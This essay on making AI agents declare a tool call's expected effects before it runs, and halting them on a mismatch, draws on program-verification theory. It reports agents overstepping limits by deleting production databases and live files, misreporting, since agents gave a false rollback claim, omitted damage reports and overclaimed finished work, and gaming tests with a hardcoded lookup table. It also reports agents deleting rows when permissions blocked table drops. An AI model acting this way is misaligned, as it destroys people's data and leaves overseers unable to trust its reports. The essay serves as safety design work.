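# Requiring AI Agents to State Expected Effects Before Acting and to Halt on Mismatch

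## The procedure and the ideas behind it

An AI agent is a language model that issues a command, reads the result, and repeats until it has finished a task. Agents now change files, databases and online accounts, and some of those changes are hard to reverse. One safeguard is to require the agent to state what an action will change before taking it. Ordinary software outside the model then compares the statement with the real system and stops the agent if they don't match. This rule is recent for language models, but its parts are mostly decades old and come from the theory of program correctness, computer security and early work on robots.

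*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this kind of error, in which an airline's agent cancels a reservation without first checking that the passenger is eligible. Suppose the passenger has already flown the outbound leg, and the airline's rules forbid cancelling a partly used booking. The cancel command is valid, so the database accepts it, and the agent reads a success message and moves on to the refund. No error message appears, even though the agent wrongly assumed that the booking could be cancelled.

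### The five steps

The model only produces text. Some of that text is tool calls, which name a tool (a shell, a database client, the airline's booking service) and the arguments to pass to it. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs each call and returns the result to the model as text. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that an agent's reasoning has outside effects only through its tool calls. The harness is therefore the natural place for a check, since every call passes through it and it can block any of them.

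For the cancellation of RES123, the procedure would run like this:

1. Declare. The agent submits its command together with a declaration, a statement of the effects it expects. Here: one row of the reservations table changes, RES123, from "active" to "cancelled"; the passenger has flown no leg of it; nothing else changes. The harness stores the declaration so that the agent cannot revise it afterwards.
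2. Probe. The harness runs probes, queries that read the system without changing it. It looks up RES123 and counts the flown legs.
3. Write. If the answers fit the declaration, the harness runs the command. Where the system allows it, this is a held write: the harness makes the change provisionally, for instance inside an open database transaction, and can still discard it.
4. Compare. The harness sets the declaration against the actual effects, meaning the changes that the command really made according to something other than the agent's own account, such as the database's change log.
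5. Halt or continue. A difference between the declaration and the evidence is a mismatch, and on a mismatch the harness stops the agent. Otherwise it keeps the change and the agent goes on.

In the airline case, the agent would halt at the probe, which finds one flown leg where the declaration allows none. The probe catches this only if the declaration mentions flown legs, and an agent that does not know the rule will probably leave that condition out.

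Other errors appear only when the actual effects are compared with the expected ones. Suppose the database has a trigger, a routine that runs automatically whenever a certain row changes, that also releases the passenger's hotel room. A record of what changed might reveal this, but looking up the reservation beforehand would not.

### Preconditions and postconditions

The form of the declaration goes back to 1969, when the computer scientist Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, proposed a notation for proofs about programs. In today's spelling it is {P} C {Q}: if P holds before the command C starts, then Q holds when C finishes. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. (Hoare put the braces around the program instead.) Two examples, for a count of free seats:

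```
{ seats = 12 }   seats := seats - 1   { seats = 11 }
{ seats > 0 }    seats := seats - 1   { seats >= 0 }
```

Hoare's rule for assignments works backwards from the postcondition. Replacing every x in the postcondition with f gives the condition that must hold before the assignment x := f. For seats ≥ 0 to hold after the second line, seats − 1 ≥ 0 must hold before it, which for whole numbers is the same as seats > 0. A harness can choose its probes the same way, by starting from the declared result and working out what must be true now for the command to produce it.

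A further rule joins commands into sequences, with the postcondition of one command serving as the precondition of the next. An unnoticed mismatch therefore tends to spoil more than one step, because the agent's later commands depend on a condition that no longer holds.

Under Hoare's rules, a declaration can also be correct but give almost no information. If a command ensures Q, it ensures anything that Q implies. So if "RES123 changes to cancelled" is a valid postcondition, "some reservation changes" is valid too, and the condition "true" is valid for every command.

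Hoare noted that the triple's guarantee holds only if the program terminates, a limit that matters more for agents than for small programs. A tool call that times out poses a similar problem, since the write may or may not have gone through. Hoare also assumed that evaluating a condition has no side effects, and the procedure makes this a requirement by allowing probes only to read.

### Contracts between caller and routine

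Hoare wanted proofs, which cover every run of a program at once. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, made the same conditions part of the program text, where the computer can test them as the program runs. Meyer's model is a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing for a package that is too heavy or unpaid. In Eiffel, the programming language that Meyer uses, a routine that adds a child to a node of a tree carries a contract of this kind:

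```
require   new /= Void
ensure    new.parent = Current;  child_count = old child_count + 1
```

The caller must supply a node that exists, and the routine must attach it to the current node and raise the count of children by one. `old` means the value on entry, so whatever tests the postcondition must record that value before the routine starts. Similarly, a harness needs some record from before the write to confirm that exactly one row changed.

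The contract also assigns fault, so a broken precondition is a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. Meyer insists that neither is a special case for the program to handle in passing. This is the main argument for halting, because a mismatch is evidence that someone's understanding of the system is wrong. Meyer's routines have two main ways to respond. After restoring a consistent state, they can either try again or give up and report failure to the caller, which Meyer calls "organized panic". Halting an agent is also organized panic, except that the agent may be unable to restore the earlier state, for example after sending an email.

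The rule about fault needs some adjustment for agents. The agent is the caller and the tool is the supplier, but the agent writes the postcondition for a tool that somebody else built. If a database operation's effects differ from the declaration, the database is probably working as designed and the agent has misunderstood it. Meyer's description of run-time checking as comparing "what the software does against what its author thinks it does" fits this case better than the courier example.

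Meyer also noticed that contracts weaken when several processes share the same data. A caller may test that a queue has room and then find it full, because another caller inserted something in between. Similarly, another process can change the data between an agent's probe and the write that the probe permits.

### What must stay the same

Meyer's postcondition for the tree leaves something out. A routine that added the new child and also scrambled the labels on every other node would satisfy it. The part of a specification that says what must stay unchanged is the frame condition, and later specification languages have a clause for it. In JML, a notation for Java programs, the clause begins with "assignable". In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, it begins with "modifies":

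```
JML:     assignable status;    ensures status == CANCELLED;
Dafny:   modifies booking      ensures booking.status == Cancelled
```

Each clause lists the existing data that the routine may change, and so forbids changes to the rest. JML's line allows changes only to the `status` field, while Dafny's allows changes to any field of `booking`. Naming the one row that a cancellation may change takes a single line, whereas listing the million rows it should leave alone would be impractical.

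An agent's declaration also needs a line stating that nothing else changes, and this is the hardest line to test. Dafny's checker can prove from the program text that no statement writes elsewhere. A harness usually has no access to the booking service's code, so it can only look for changes inside its observation boundary, the set of objects and channels where it can detect them. The hotel room from the earlier example may well be outside that boundary.

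### Verdicts on a single run

We can't give proofs of this kind for a language model's next command, but runtime verification requires less. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define it as the study of techniques for checking whether one run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. A monitor reads the events so far and outputs a verdict. It doesn't need a model of the system's internals, so it also works on black boxes, and a language model can be treated as one here.

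The record is always shorter than the full run, which is why two verdicts are too few. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use true, false and inconclusive. The verdict is false if no continuation of the run could satisfy the property, true if every continuation would, and inconclusive in all other cases. They illustrate this with a rule that nothing bad may happen before a start-up routine has run. With a cancellation as the bad event and an eligibility check as the routine, the verdicts come out like this:

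```
look up RES123, cancel RES123   ->  false
look up RES123                  ->  inconclusive
```

If the eligibility check comes next in the second run, the verdict becomes true and stays true whatever follows. (The rule governs only the order of events. A passenger who fails the check needs a separate rule.)

Declarations also need a third verdict, "undetermined". In runtime verification, this verdict covers missing evidence about the future, but an agent can also lack evidence about the present, for example when a probe times out or reads a copy of the database that lags a few seconds behind. Counting such a result as a match would let unchecked writes through.

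### What stopping a program can enforce

Runtime verification by itself only detects violations. A monitor that can also stop the program it watches can enforce rules, but Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens".

The argument starts from what the monitor has to go on, which is the steps of the present run and nothing else. The rule must therefore judge each run by itself, without reference to other runs the program might have made. Write P(τ) for "the run τ obeys the rule". If a finite run τ breaks the rule, every longer run that begins with τ must break it too: not P(τ) implies not P(τσ), for any continuation σ. The reason is that the program might end right after τ, so the monitor cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope that a later step will mend it. Finally, any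 run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never have an occasion to act. Two of Schneider's examples, in plain words:

```
enforceable:       after reading a file, the program sends no message
not enforceable:   after the customer pays, the seller delivers
```

A monitor can stop a seller that has been paid from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver. If the seller does nothing, halting it would hardly help the customer. Similarly, halting the airline's agent can enforce "cancel no reservation except RES123" but not "the passenger receives the refund."

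Schneider's monitor stops the program when it is about to take a forbidden step. Xiao and colleagues apply this to tool calls by blocking a call that would break a rule irreparably. Once the forbidden step is in the record, nothing the program does next, including stopping, can undo the violation. The probe can prevent harm because it runs before the write. The comparison runs after the write, so it can only keep the agent from taking further steps that build on the harm, unless the harness has held the write and can still discard it.

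In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine the result by separating actions that a monitor can control from actions that it can only observe. The harness can control a tool call, but it can at best observe a trigger that fires inside the database after the call has gone through.

Schneider's result also assumes that the program cannot tamper with the monitor and that the monitor's input is complete. A monitor can fully enforce a rule about sending messages only if it detects every way to send one, and some of those ways may lie deep inside the system. Similarly, an agent with shell access may have many ways to reach the same database.

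A rule made stricter for safety still enforces the intended one, but it also forbids harmless runs and, in the extreme case, all runs. For agents, the result is false halts, in which the agent stops even though its action would have been correct.

### A forerunner in robot planning

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute met the practical side of the problem around 1970, with a wheeled robot that had a push bar and a television camera. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, argued that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings must be able to monitor whether its plan is succeeding. The robot's planner, STRIPS, worked from descriptions of actions. Each description gave the action's preconditions, the statements it would make false and the statements it would make true. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning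 and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describe the effects of going through a door into room R2 roughly as follows:

```
delete:   INROOM(ROBOT, any room)
add:      INROOM(ROBOT, R2)
```

STRIPS left any fact that was on neither an action's add list nor its delete list unchanged in its model. This default served as a frame condition, but STRIPS did not test whether it held.

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX1, the program that carried out the plans. For each point in a plan, PLANEX1 computes the set of conditions that the remaining steps rely on, working back from the end. The final set contains the statements that STRIPS used to prove the task complete. The set before each action contains that action's preconditions, plus everything in the next set that the action does not bring about. If every condition in a set holds and the remaining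 actions work as described, the rest of the plan will succeed. PLANEX1 tests these sets before every step, starting with the last. If the final set holds, the task is complete. If an earlier set holds, PLANEX1 runs the action that follows it. If none holds, STRIPS has to make a new plan. Fikes compares the sets to the assertions in Robert Floyd's method of program verification, which Hoare also built on.

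Fikes describes how this should work when the robot has to push three boxes together and its model of its surroundings is wrong. The robot bumps into a box that is missing from the model, photographs it and tries another route. It finds that the first box is already next to the second, so it skips that push. Then it finds that a door the model shows as open is closed, so STRIPS plans a way around through a third room.

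PLANEX1 tested its conditions against the system's own model, which the sensors corrected as the robot moved. An error in the model, such as a closed door recorded as open, could therefore go unnoticed until the robot reached the door. An agent makes the same mistake when it relies on what it read from a database ten minutes ago, and it can avoid this by checking the live system.

PLANEX1 also tested only the conditions that the rest of the plan needed. If the robot had knocked over a lamp that no later action required, the test would not have detected it. Such side effects are a large part of the worry when an agent works in a company's database.

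### Who writes the conditions

In this older work, people wrote each condition once and reused it. The programmer of a tree routine states one contract for every future call, and a single description of going through a door applied to all doors. An agent's declaration, by contrast, may be new for each action, and the model that proposes the action may also write the declaration. In He et al.'s system, which is closer to the older practice, a language model drafts a contract for each tool, people validate it, and the system reuses it across tasks.

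A declaration written for one command can be more specific than a permanent contract. For a general database tool, a permanent contract can require little more than a well-formed statement, whereas a declaration can specify that only RES123 will change. However, a single misunderstanding can make both the command and the declaration wrong. If the passenger meant RES132 and the agent read RES123, the agent will declare a change to RES123, make that change, and pass the check.

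In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. They treated each call as a triple {P} C {Q} in which Q holds only where the surrounding program checks it. Checks appeared both before and after the call in 82% of these places, but only 5.3% satisfied the whole contract that the call needed. Weng and colleagues had one AI agent derive each contract from a description of the call's purpose, without access to the code, because an analyst who reads the code first tends to overlook whatever the code omits. An agent that writes its command before its declaration is in a similar position, so it may be worth having a different author write the declaration.

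## Deciding which actions need a declaration

Many of an agent's calls only look something up. A declaration that nothing will change would slow these calls down without preventing any damage, so it makes sense to ask for more as the possible harm grows:

| Kind of action | Example | What the agent must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Read | list a folder, query a table | nothing |
| Small write in the agent's own workspace, with a known way to undo it | edit a file that version control also holds | the target and how to undo the change |
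| Wide, shared or irreversible write | delete a folder tree, change a live database, send an email | which objects change, how many and how, and that nothing else changes |

A write is wide if it affects many objects, or a number that nobody knows beforehand. It is shared if other people or programs use the data, and irreversible if the operator has no tested way to restore the earlier state. A write with any of these properties needs the full declaration. Cancelling RES123 changes only one row, but it needs the full declaration because the whole airline uses that live database. A harness should also require the full declaration for any call it can't classify.

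### Labels for tools

The simplest way to apply the rule is to label every tool in advance. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop where each tool carries one of four labels. Each label comes with a rule of conduct:

| Label | Meaning | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | computes from its arguments alone | turn "next Friday" into a date | skip it if the value is already known |
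| Read | looks at the state without changing it | find events, get an order | don't repeat it unless a write came in between |
| Write | makes a change that someone can correct later | move an event, add to the cart | first read the state it changes |
| Destructive | makes a change that nobody can take back | delete an event, send an email, pay | propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Whether an action counts as write or destructive depends on its consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it is destructive because the recipients have read it.

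Pure and read tools need no declaration, and destructive ones need a full one. The write label is too coarse for the sorting rule, since it covers both a private draft and a price list that a thousand customers see. EffectWorld records some of the missing information in a footprint, a pattern that names the resources a tool reads and writes:

```
update_event   reads and writes   event:{event_id}
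find_events    reads              event:*
```

An argument that is unknown when the check runs becomes a wildcard. If the resources a call writes include a wildcard, the harness should treat the call as wide.

A separate flag marks idempotent tools, for which two identical calls leave the same state as one. Moving an event to Friday is idempotent, but creating an event isn't, because a second call creates a duplicate. After a timeout, the harness can use the flag to check whether a retry is safe. Agents are bad at judging this themselves. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li in which frontier agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. However, the flag is a poor guide to harm, since cancelling an order is both idempotent and destructive.

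In EffectWorld, the tool designers assign the labels, and a program uses them to check recorded runs. By default, the model gets the rules in words and doesn't see the labels. The small model that Kovalenko and Redchych started from still deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times on one set of test tasks. Training helped, but models that had never seen the labels learned to confirm based on particular tool names, and did so much less reliably with new tools. The harness should therefore apply the labels itself.

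Labels for real tools are usually set through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A tool's supplier can label it as read-only, destructive or idempotent, but under the specification these labels are only advisory. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools, which found that the labels were widespread but too coarse to show what a call does. An operator who connects a tool should therefore check its labels or assign them from scratch.

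Labeling each tool also fails for shells and database clients, because one tool can run almost any command. The best-known accidents happened with these tools. For them, the harness has to decide which individual commands need a declaration.

### Four incidents

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes how an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database during an announced code freeze in July 2025. The founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using the agent to build an application. The agent told the founder that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback later restored the data. A declaration requirement would have made the agent state that it was deleting production tables. If it expected to delete them, every probe would have matched its declaration, so no mismatch would have halted it. Querying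 the name of the connected database would have helped only if the agent believed it was working on a test copy. A standing rule from the operator that no declaration may include production during a freeze would be better protection here. The agent's wrong answer about the rollback is also a good reason not to let an agent judge for itself whether its action is reversible.

The DataTalks.Club case of February 2026 is much more favourable to probes. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on the blog alexeyondata. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build everything again. Grigorev stopped it and told the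 agent to remove only the duplicates. The agent then unpacked an archive from the old computer, replaced the current state file with the older one, and ran `terraform destroy`. Because the older file listed the production platform, the command deleted the database and its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff took 24 hours to restore the data.

A declaration for that command would have read roughly "removes the resources created this evening, and nothing else". Terraform can list what a command would destroy before running it, and the list would have included the production database, which held two and a half years of coursework. An agent might still have mistaken the entries for duplicates, so the harness should also have looked up in Amazon's records when each resource was created.

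In April 2026, an agent working on a task in staging (a test copy of a system) deleted a storage volume belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reports that a single call to the hosting company Railway deleted the production (live) database and all backups on the volume in nine seconds. Given its task, the agent would presumably have declared that the call would delete one staging volume and leave production unchanged. A query for the services that use the volume would have shown that this declaration was wrong.

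The case with the most deleted files dates from September 2026, and the only evidence for it is the developer's own account. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces it to a since-deleted Reddit post, which reported that the agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The agent had to rebuild a mirror, a copy of the project for testing fixes, and wrote its own script to delete the old one. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, explains that the mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the working project. Of the 55,550 deletions in its log, only 7,332 were of files in the mirror. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), all that survived of the project's version history was a list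 of file names, without the contents needed to restore the files.

The right declaration is 7,332 files, all inside the mirror. Choosing a probe to check it is harder than writing it. A count that skips linked folders would have returned 7,332 and allowed the deletion. A count that follows links, as the script did, would have returned far more and stopped the deletion, unless the agent had taken its declared number from the same count. The safest probe resolves every path to its real location and checks whether any are outside the mirror.

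OpenAI's GPT-5.6 made a similar error. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports of deleted files, most commonly from users who gave the model full access without a sandbox. The model tried to point the variable `$HOME` at a temporary folder, then deleted the user's real home folder by mistake. A declaration would have exposed this if it had given the full path instead of repeating `$HOME`.

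### Mistakes in nine databases

News reports cover incidents that went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often a mistake causes lasting damage. Kaya and colleagues measured this in a study preregistered in October 2026, with the hypotheses and main measures fixed before the main run. In one part, scripts applied 22 typical mistakes to four database engines with no model involved. In the other, six small open models worked on tasks with hidden hazards across nine engines, for 9,468 trials in all. The tasks included cleaning up staging and freeing disk space.

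The synthetic shop in each database had protected rows, one in every fifty. The preregistered outcome was the share of trials in which the agent destroyed or altered protected rows beyond what the task called for, and the engine's own recovery functions could not bring them back. The figures below are for the four main models with each engine as it ships, at about 432 trials per engine:

| Engine | Permanent loss (preregistered) | Permanent loss of original rows (post hoc) | What the engine could undo in this setup |
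|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0.0% | 0.0% | dropped or emptied tables, from automatic snapshots |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.9% | dropped tables, for 480 seconds |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 1.2% | nothing |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.2% | nothing |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 3.2% | nothing |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 11.1% | nothing |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 4.9% | nothing after the commit |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 7.2% | nothing after the commit |
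| SQLite | 15.5% | 6.0% | nothing after the commit |

The third column is there because 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. Most of these came from a task that told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list didn't include the backup. Kaya and colleagues added this count after seeing the first results.

Agents made destructive mistakes on Cassandra and ClickHouse as often as anywhere else. Before recovery, protected rows were missing or altered in 14.4% and 15.7% of trials, respectively. The low final figures depend on recovery tests that Kaya and colleagues also added after the first tables and ran seconds after each mistake. On MySQL, their setup had purged the change log that might have allowed recovery on a real server.

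The ranking of the other engines is uncertain because the 432 trials come from only 36 versions of 12 tasks. An interval that accounts for this runs from 7% to 25% for MySQL. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of engine, with permanent loss ranging from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four models. Kaya and colleagues did not test frontier models, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

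Valkey had the most losses of original rows, and the reason was mostly a detail of the layout. Valkey numbers its databases, and every connection starts in database 0. Here production was in database 0 and staging in database 1, as the instructions told the agent. In a post hoc count, 38 of the 57 trials with permanent loss came from agents that tried to clear staging without first switching to database 1. In 23 of them the command was `FLUSHDB`, which empties the current database, and so it emptied production. The other 15 used `FLUSHALL`, which empties every database wherever the connection is. For `FLUSHDB`, the check would be short:

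```
declared:   FLUSHDB empties database 1 (staging)
probe:      CLIENT INFO   ->   db=0
```

The harness has to run this probe on the agent's own connection, because a new connection would start in database 0 whatever the agent had done.

After causing damage, the agents often failed to report what they had changed. On the preregistered measure, 172 of 739 damaging trials (23.3%) ended with no report, a report that nothing had changed, or a report that named no changed object. The hypothesis required a share clearly above 25%, so it was not supported. Kaya and colleagues later read the 49 written reports among the 172 trials and found 23 accurate, which lowers the share to 20.2%. This is a lower bound because they did not reread the reports that had passed. In most of the trials still counted, the agent had run out of turns before writing a report. A harness that waits for the agent to describe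 its effects would have nothing to compare in many of the worst cases.

### The same command on different systems

The scripted mistakes gave a less varied picture. Kaya and colleagues had predicted that at least 30% of them would lead to different permanent losses on different engines, but only 1 of the 21 applicable mistakes did. The four engines in this part were PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, none of which can undo a committed mistake by default. The exception was a table dropped inside a transaction:

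```
BEGIN;  DROP TABLE orders;  ROLLBACK;

PostgreSQL, SQLite:   the table is back
MySQL, MariaDB:       the table is gone
```

MySQL and MariaDB commit the open transaction before they drop a table, so neither the drop nor the earlier writes in that transaction can be rolled back. A drop in an open transaction is therefore classified as irreversible on these two engines and reversible on the other two. Whether a harness can hold a write also depends on details like this, but that question belongs to the later step of committing.

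Whether destroyed data can be recovered depends as much on settings as on the database engine. With each vendor's minimum recommended backup, all four engines recovered every protected row that the scripts had destroyed. On Railway, recovery also depended on how the data was deleted. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told a customer that a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions on the website. PocketOS lost its volume through the API the same month. Abdelwahab says on Railway's blog that Railway recovered the data and has since given API deletions the same 48-hour window.

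The wording of a command is a poor basis for deciding whether it needs a declaration. Kaya and colleagues tested a list of forbidden patterns on scripted mistakes. The list blocked every table drop but none of the staging cleanups that ran against production, which are ordinary deletes with the wrong target. The same people wrote the list and the mistakes, so the failures are more informative than the successes. Agents can also destroy the same data with a different command. When permissions blocked them from emptying or dropping a table to free up space, they deleted its rows instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL (a post hoc count). Even a settings change can delete data. On Kafka, shortening the retention period makes the server discard older messages, by default within five minutes.

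The operator can settle most of these questions in advance by running the action on a test copy with the production settings and trying to undo it. Backups count only if the agent can't delete them with the same command. At DataTalks.Club the snapshots were deleted with the database, at PocketOS the backups were on the deleted volume, and in the September case the version history was in a folder that the script reached. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform, and every night restores one and queries it to confirm that it works.

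A working backup doesn't make every write reversible. Restoring yesterday's copy of a shared database discards everything other people have written since, so a write to shared data needs a full declaration even where backups exist. Recovery windows also expire. In ClickHouse, a dropped table can be restored for only eight minutes by default, so a harness that classifies the drop as reversible has to compare its actual effects with the declared ones within that time.

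## Writing the declaration

A full declaration commits the agent to details that the harness can test. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel unpaid orders older than 90 days placed by test accounts. The orders are in a staging database that several teams share, and on 5 December 2026 the agent proposes this command:

```
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE status = 'pending' AND created_at < '2026-09-06'
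  AND account_id IN (SELECT id FROM accounts WHERE is_test);
```

It expects 38 orders to go from "pending" to "cancelled" and nothing else to change.

### The fields

The agent can state this expectation more or less strictly. Each field in the table catches an error that the fields above it would miss, except for tolerance, which prevents false halts.

| Field | Entry for this task | Error it exposes |
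|---|---|---|
| Kind of act | update | the command deletes the orders |
| Target system and environment | database `shop`, staging | the connection leads to production |
| Count | 38 rows of `orders` | the command lacks the test-account condition and matches 5,210 orders |
| Object identifiers | the 38 order numbers | the command misses one test order and hits one customer's order, so the total is still 38 |
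| Old and new values | pending → cancelled | the command marks the right 38 orders as "completed" |
| What must stay unchanged | everything else in `shop` | a trigger also puts the ordered goods back into stock |
| Tolerance | `updated_at` may change | (prevents a halt over a routine timestamp) |

Some ordinary software already enforces declared counts, though usually as upper limits. PostgREST, a server that gives programs access to a PostgreSQL database over the web, accepts a limit with each request. In the example in its *Prefer Header* documentation, a client asks to delete at most 10 rows, but the request matches 14, so the server refuses it. The server ignores the limit unless the client also asks for strict handling. An upper limit also doesn't stop a command that changes too few rows, or none. Liquibase, a tool for managing database changes, has a similar check with a default limit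 of 50 rows, described in *max affected rows allowed update*. In the documentation's example, a violation has the severity "INFO" and return code 0, which most scripts treat as success.

The declaration needs old values because the final state can hide a mistake. If someone had just paid for one of the 38 orders and the agent cancelled it by its number, the database would still end up with 38 cancelled orders. New values matter most when the action involves an amount. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test task in which an agent cancels the undelivered part of order ORD-7281 and refunds 35. Raising the refund to 36 in that task left the kind of act, the count and the order number correct.

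People who write checks often forget to say what must stay unchanged. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) contains 555 tasks in customer-management software. It specifies the arguments of tool calls in 493 of them, but protects data against unwanted changes in only 45. The harness should therefore add a line by default stating that nothing else will change. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies this rule in a test suite for agents that work with copies of services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Each assertion gives the type of change (added, deleted or updated), the table, conditions on the fields and the expected count. A task fails if any change matches no assertion, unless that change affects only fields on a list of exceptions, such as `updated_at`.

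That list is a tolerance, without which the 38 new timestamps would halt a correct cancellation. The tolerance should be narrow, so the declaration lets `updated_at` change only in the 38 rows and only to the time of the write. A command that backdated the orders would still trigger a halt. New rows need a tolerance too, because the database assigns their identifiers during the write. Zhang and colleagues match new items in a shopping cart by their business fields and ignore the assigned identifiers and list order. Some services also show a change only after a delay. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) warns that overly strict checks trigger needless retries on such services, while incomplete checks can count partial success as success.

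### Repeated effects

A set ignores repetition, so {a, a} is the same set as {a}. This makes it a poor format for effects, since a payment that goes through twice would look like a payment that went through once. Zhang and colleagues use a multiset, which keeps repetitions, in EffectMatch, their system for checking changes before the database saves them. With A for the declared effects and E for the actual ones, a double payment looks like this:

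```
A      = {{ pay 50 to supplier 12 }}
E      = {{ pay 50 to supplier 12, pay 50 to supplier 12 }}
E - A  = {{ pay 50 to supplier 12 }}     extra
A - E  = {{ }}                           missing
```

The two agree only if both differences are empty. In the order task, the 38 effects have different order numbers, so a set would keep all 38. But if the harness recorded only "update one row of orders" for each effect, a set would reduce the 38 identical entries to one and lose the count.

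The declaration must also fix whether E contains every write or only the net change. To find the net change, the harness compares the data before and after:

```
added     = rows whose key exists only afterwards
deleted   = rows whose key existed only before
updated   = rows with the same key and different contents
```

If an agent cancels an order, sets it back to "pending" and cancels it again, the net change is one cancellation, but the database has carried out three writes. A shop that emails the buyer at every change of status would send three emails. The declaration should therefore count every write when each has its own consequences, as with payments and messages, or when other people can see the intermediate states.

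Where only the final state matters, comparing the net change is better than comparing every write, because agents often repeat or correct a step. Zhang and colleagues duplicated a tool call in 36 runs of business tasks, and 27 still ended in the approved state. Comparing every write could have halted those 27 runs for no benefit. Whoever sets up the check has to choose between the two methods before the action runs, or the agent could pick whichever one matches its declaration.

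### The declaration in full

For the order task, the harness would store this:

```
request     "cancel unpaid orders older than 90 days placed by test accounts"
kind        update
target      database shop, environment staging
count       exactly 38 rows of orders
objects     orders 20117, 20164, 20188, ...  (all 38 numbers)
before      status = pending
            created_at earlier than 2026-09-06 00:00 UTC
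            no row in payments for the order
            account is on the QA team's list of test accounts
after       status = cancelled
unchanged   everything else in shop
tolerance   updated_at of these 38 rows may become the time of the write
compare     net change
source      38 = matching orders of the accounts on the QA team's list
```

The "before" lines contain the preconditions, including facts that the command won't change. For example, a "pending" order isn't necessarily unpaid, because a payment may have arrived that the shop hasn't recorded in the status yet. The cut-off is a fixed date because, with "90 days ago", orders placed on 6 September would join the list overnight and could make the count wrong.

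The "source" line says where the expected number comes from, which should not be the filter that the write will use. An agent could easily get its number by running a count with the same `WHERE` clause as the command. That number would match whether or not the filter was right, unless the data changed in between. Suppose someone has set the `is_test` flag on three real accounts by mistake, and each has one old unpaid order:

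| Source of the expected number | Expected | Rows the command would change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command's own filter | 41 | 41 | match |
| The QA team's list | 38 | 41 | mismatch |

A differently worded query that also reads the `is_test` flag would repeat the mistake. Better sources for the expected effect are a list that other people maintain, a number in the user's request, or the records of another system, such as the payment provider. A separate calculation can also work. For a task that imports 200 customers, Zhang and colleagues computed the expected rows from the import file and the initial database without running the agent's SQL.

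The independent source may be wrong. If the QA team has forgotten to list an account, the agent will halt on a correct command, and somebody will have to update the list. Where no other source exists, the agent should state in the declaration that the number comes from the filter. The declaration then protects only against changes between the count and the write.

### Who writes it

The agent is the natural choice to write the declaration, since it already knows what it intends to do, but it then sets the standard for its own work. Zhang and colleagues call this "self-attestation" and require the application to supply the expected outcome instead. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to distrust agents' reports on their own work. On 87 tasks, each of seven models claimed to have finished more often than the official tests confirmed, by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage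 points.

Those agents were judging their own claims about finished work. A declaration is a prediction that the harness checks, so overconfidence alone would lead to a halt. The declaration could still repeat the agent's misreading, as with RES123 and RES132, or be too weak for the check to fail.

The argument for having the agent write the declaration is that nobody else can specify an open-ended task in detail. If the user asks for "a tidy staging database", no rule written in advance will specify which rows to delete. The declaration also lets the user catch a misunderstanding before the agent acts, since a user who reads that the agent expects to delete 5,210 orders will probably object.

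Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, found that agents can be surprisingly frank about cheating. Their harness runs a shell command only if the model picks its type from a list of seven and gives a reason. They gave two open models programming tasks with faulty tests that no honest solution could pass. The models cheated in 49 runs, and in 44 of them the reasons they gave revealed the cheating. One model, for example, described "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values". However, human readers had to notice this, and a model trying to hide its cheating might have written something else.

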